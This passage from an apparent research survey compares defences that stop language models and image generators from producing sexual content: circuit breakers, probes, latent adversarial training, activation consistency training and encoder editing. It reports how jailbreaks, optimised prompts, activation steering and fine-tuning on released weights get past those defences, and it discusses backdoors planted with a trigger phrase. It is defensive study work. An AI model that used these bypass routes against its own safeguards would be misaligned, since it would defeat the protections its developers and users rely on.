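Rerouting makes the model a detector, since it has to detect harmful text before its answer can become incoherent. Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with ordinary probes trained on the same data. The probes scored the activations at every token of the answer, and a refusal replaced the answer if any score exceeded a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that probes and circuit breakers refused about the same share of harmless requests.

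| Defence | Mistral-7B, average attack success | Llama-3-8B, average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The averages cover plain requests and four attacks. Circuit breakers did better on both, although on Mistral-7B the neural network did slightly better against optimised input vectors (13.0% compared with 15.7%). The comparison favoured the probes because the attacker did not know about them. Bailey and colleagues found that white-box attacks can reduce a probe's recall to zero, which suggests that an attacker who knew about the probes could do much better.

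An independent researcher who had expected probes to match circuit breakers reran the experiments with the released code. He accepted that the linear probe was a fair baseline and that circuit breakers had beaten it, but thought a probe tuned as carefully would probably match them. For example, taking the highest score over all tokens worked much better than taking the mean, so a careless choice of pooling could have decided the result. His attacks with optimised vectors appeared to succeed 50% to 56% of the time on 50 prompts, far above the published 9.6%. He traced the difference to the automated judge, whose verdicts Zou and colleagues had checked by hand.

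If the two methods perform about equally well, practical differences matter more. An operator can raise a probe's threshold for adults and lower it for teenagers, whereas a circuit breaker is part of the weights and works the same way for every user. But anyone who downloads published weights also gets the circuit breaker built into them, while a probe is separate from the weights.

### Training under worst-case disturbances

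Latent adversarial training uses attacks on the activations as training material. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two parts. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into a completion. An attacker looks for a small disturbance δ that makes the forbidden completion ỹ as likely as possible:

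choose δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with |δ| ≤ ε

The developer then updates the weights so that the model writes the permitted completion y despite the disturbance:

choose the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

L is the usual loss for predicting text, and ε limits the size of the disturbance. Training alternates between the two steps. For sexual text, x could be a request for an explicit scene, ỹ the scene itself, and y a non-explicit version. The method doesn't need a list of attack prompts, because the attacker changes the model's internal states directly, and these are the states that such prompts would have to produce.

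The team disturbed four evenly spaced layers of the network, only at the prompt tokens. They also trained on ordinary conversations to limit side effects. For jailbreaks, they combined the method with attacks on the input vectors like those Xhonneux and colleagues had used. The table shows attack success on general harmful requests for Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with both kinds of attack |
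|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Search for a string of characters | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus such a string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

None of the tests used optimised input vectors or disturbed activations, so they do not show how well the model would resist a soft prompt. The comparison with plain refusal training also does not separate the effect of disturbing the activations from the effect of attacking the input vectors. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The team still found prompts by hand that worked, and human red-teamers in the later Scale AI study also got past a model with latent adversarial training.

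A second experiment tested more directly whether the training can reach a hidden ability. The team took five models in which other researchers had planted a backdoor, so that a trigger phrase made the model answer harmfully. Ordinary preference training without knowledge of the trigger did little to remove the backdoor. In one model, the score for safe behaviour when the trigger appeared rose from −10.1 to −4.3, which still meant mostly unsafe answers. When the team also disturbed the model's activations during training, the score rose to 2.5. The training had weakened the response to a trigger that was absent from the training data, and a defence against unknown prompts for erotica would have to do the same. The team says that its results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the internal mechanism behind a behaviour.

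### Activation consistency training

A disguised request often works because the model fails to treat it like the plain one. Activation consistency training tries to close this gap. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, pair each plain harmful request with a rewrite that the original model would answer, and train the model to have the same activations for both just before it begins to respond:

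loss = Σ over layers and shared tokens of |h(disguised) − h₀(plain)|²

Here h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The shared tokens are the ones at the end of both prompts, usually about six markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. Applying the same loss to ordinary requests, with identical prompts on both sides, helps preserve the model's other abilities. Each model needed only about 100 harmful pairs.

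The team compared this with a method that instead trains the model to give a disguised request the same written response as the plain one. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, rewarding it for prompts that worked. The attacker could make up to 40 attempts at each harmful request. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, and the accuracy on a general knowledge test before and after activation training.

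| Model | No defence | Output training | Activation training | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% → 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% → 70.1% |

These are strong results, because each attacker could learn from its failures against the model it was attacking. The defence did reduce general ability, by up to eight percentage points. The team also tested replacing the model's private reasoning with reasoning that favoured compliance. Every model with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output training often complied.

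But the defence looks like suppression. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the defended and original models' activations to get one direction per layer. Adding it to the original Qwen3-8B made the model refuse jailbreaks. Subtracting it from the defended version made that version comply again, and at the highest strength it answered most jailbreaks. Anyone who can change the activations can therefore undo much of the training. The team did not test gradient-based white-box attacks or further training of the defended model.

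The method has two further gaps for sexual text. It trains the model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one, so it can help only if the model already refuses plain requests for erotica. It also acts at the start of the model's answer. If the user asks for an innocent adventure and the story turns sexual unprompted, as in AI Dungeon, the training has no disguised request to match with a plain one.

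### Toxic training data

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a case in which including some toxic text in a model's original training data, rather than filtering it all out, made toxic output easier to suppress later. The researchers trained small models on data containing different shares of posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board with a lot of abusive language. Without steering, models trained on more 4chan data produced more toxic output. When the researchers steered the models away from toxic text, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%. Above 10% it rose again, but it stayed below that of a steered model trained on clean data.

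In the model trained with 10% toxic data, even weak steering reduced toxicity more than all the baseline methods did, and it did the least damage to the model's ability to predict text. An instruction to avoid toxicity also worked better on this model than on the clean one. A plausible explanation is that a model needs enough examples of a concept to represent it separately from related ones. A model trained on very little erotica might represent it together with romance and anatomy, and steering away from one would then affect all three.

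The 10% figure probably depends on the model's size and training data, and toxicity under steering measures how well the model can be controlled, not how well it resists attack. The result is most useful to a company that runs the model itself and can keep steering switched on. If the weights are published, the approach may increase toxicity, because a user who leaves out the steering gets a model more toxic than one trained on clean data.

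### Nudity in image generators

Researchers have attacked and repaired blocks on sexual content most often in image generators, where the target is usually nudity in pictures made from a written prompt. Early blocking methods mostly changed the network that draws the image, while several newer ones change the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, NeurIPS 2025) retrains the encoder so that sexual prompts produce the vectors of harmless ones.

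Their method, called DES, first finds the safe prompt whose vector s is least similar to the vector u of each unsafe prompt. It then subtracts a multiple of the vector n for the word "nudity":

target = s − βn / |n|

Training moves each unsafe vector u towards its target using the loss 1 − cos(u, target), where cos is cosine similarity. It moves the vector n for "nudity" towards that of an empty prompt using the loss 1 − cos(n, empty), and keeps safe vectors close to their original positions. Training took 90 seconds on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts.

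The table compares DES with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model. An automated nudity detector judged the images. The second column averages results across four collections of adversarial prompts. In the third, the attacker has white-box access and optimises a prompt against the defended model. In the fourth, a program uses images of the erased concept to adjust the input vector of an invented word until the defended model can draw the concept. The last column measures how much the model's ordinary images differ from real photographs, so lower is better.

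| Method | Adversarial prompts | White-box prompts | Learned input vectors | Image quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.0% | 95.8% | 35.1% | 16.6 |
| UCE | 23.6% | 67.6% | 25.7% | 17.0 |
| ESD | 15.4% | 60.6% | 18.1% | 17.8 |
| GLoCE | 2.9% | 64.1% | 21.8% | 21.2 |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 24.7% | 4.3% | 21.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 19.7% | 6.2% | 18.9 |
| DES | 0.5% | 18.3% | 5.8% | 15.4 |

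Results on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. GLoCE let through only 2.9% of the adversarial prompts, but 64.1% of the prompts that an attacker had optimised against it. Even for DES, the rate rose from 0.5% to 18.3%. The percentages in the third column are consistent with a test of 142 prompts, so the gap between DES and AdvUnlearn amounts to two prompts and is weak evidence of which is stronger.

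The learned vectors succeeded only 35.1% of the time against the undefended model, so 5.8% is still about a sixth of the undefended rate. But several newer methods did better than UCE and ESD on every attack in the table, which suggests progress on this model. Results may be worse on newer generators. About 9% of the adversarial prompts got past DES on FLUX.1, which has more than one text encoder.

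Making AdvUnlearn and SalUn robust also made their images worse, and they sometimes left out harmless parts of a prompt, such as a bathroom or a checkered floor. DES largely avoided this. But Ahn and Jung measured image quality on captions of everyday scenes, which would not show whether the model could still draw a medical diagram or a classical nude.

DES also leaves the drawing network unchanged, so the network can still draw nudity, though the new encoder mostly stops prompts from making it do so. When users could supply a starting image as well as a prompt, attacks succeeded 18% to 26% of the time, although the detector had already classified some of the starting images as unsafe.

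There are good reasons to doubt that similar results would hold for text. An image generator can replace the meaning of a sexual prompt with something harmless and still draw a good picture, but a language model has to understand sexual words to answer a question about contraception, moderate other people's posts or even refuse a request properly. A detector can also check a complete image for particular body parts, while a story can become sexual gradually and through implication. A low rate of detected nudity is therefore encouraging evidence that developers can weaken a visual concept, but only weak evidence that they can do the same for written erotica.

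### When the attacker has the weights

The problem is hardest for developers who publish a model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. No defence can rule out retraining, because any model that can learn to write fiction can also learn to write erotica. But developers can influence how much data, computing power and skill retraining takes.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured this for knowledge of biology and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. They made an open model forget the material, then retrained it on just two examples from the forgotten texts, repeated up to 20 times. They used two forgetting methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to give the texts a low probability. RMU, a forerunner of circuit breakers, pushes the activations for those texts towards a random vector. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice tests. The share recovered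 is

(score after retraining − score after forgetting) / (original score − score after forgetting)

| Subject and method | Original | After forgetting | After retraining | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 102% |
| Biology, gradient ascent with latent adversarial training | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 80% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 45% |
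| Cybersecurity, RMU with latent adversarial training | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 35% |

Across all tests, two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance, or 59.9% with latent adversarial training. Two examples cannot contain the answers to a thousand test questions, so the forgetting methods must have mainly suppressed the knowledge and left most of it in the weights.

The advantage of latent adversarial training is also smaller than it looks from the averages. In the cybersecurity rows, the versions with and without it both regained 6.6 percentage points, and in the biology rows the version with it regained slightly more. That version still ended with lower scores because it had forgotten more to begin with. A lower final score is useful to a developer, but it doesn't mean the model relearns more slowly.

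Recovery might take more training for sexual text, since writing a coherent scene is harder than choosing the right answer from four. But the model would already have most of the skills, because developers want it to keep writing dialogue, romance and physical description. Explicit stories for adults are easy to find, and someone with the model's weights would probably need only a modest number of them. The circuit-breaker training took 20 minutes on one processor, and there is little reason to expect undoing it to take much longer.

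A sensible way to measure removal is to compare the edited model with one of the same size that has never seen erotica. Let n₁ be the number of examples that the edited model needs to write erotica as well as the original did, and n₂ the number that the inexperienced model needs. Then

relative recovery cost = n₁ / n₂

A value near 1 would mean the developer had removed nearly everything the model had learned about the concept. If the edited model needed 200 examples and a model that had never learned the concept needed 20,000, the value would be 0.01, and the ability would be almost intact. The tester should try several training settings and report the smallest number of examples that restored the ability, because an attacker will use whichever setting works best.

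Even a value of 1 may offer little protection if n₂ is small. That may be acceptable for adult erotica, but not for text that sexualises children. A model that writes adult erotica well and knows how children speak and behave may need little further training to combine the two, even if it has never seen such text. A developer who publishes weights therefore has a reason to weaken the model's ability to write adult erotica as well, although the policy might otherwise permit it. The law prevents researchers from measuring directly how much this would help.
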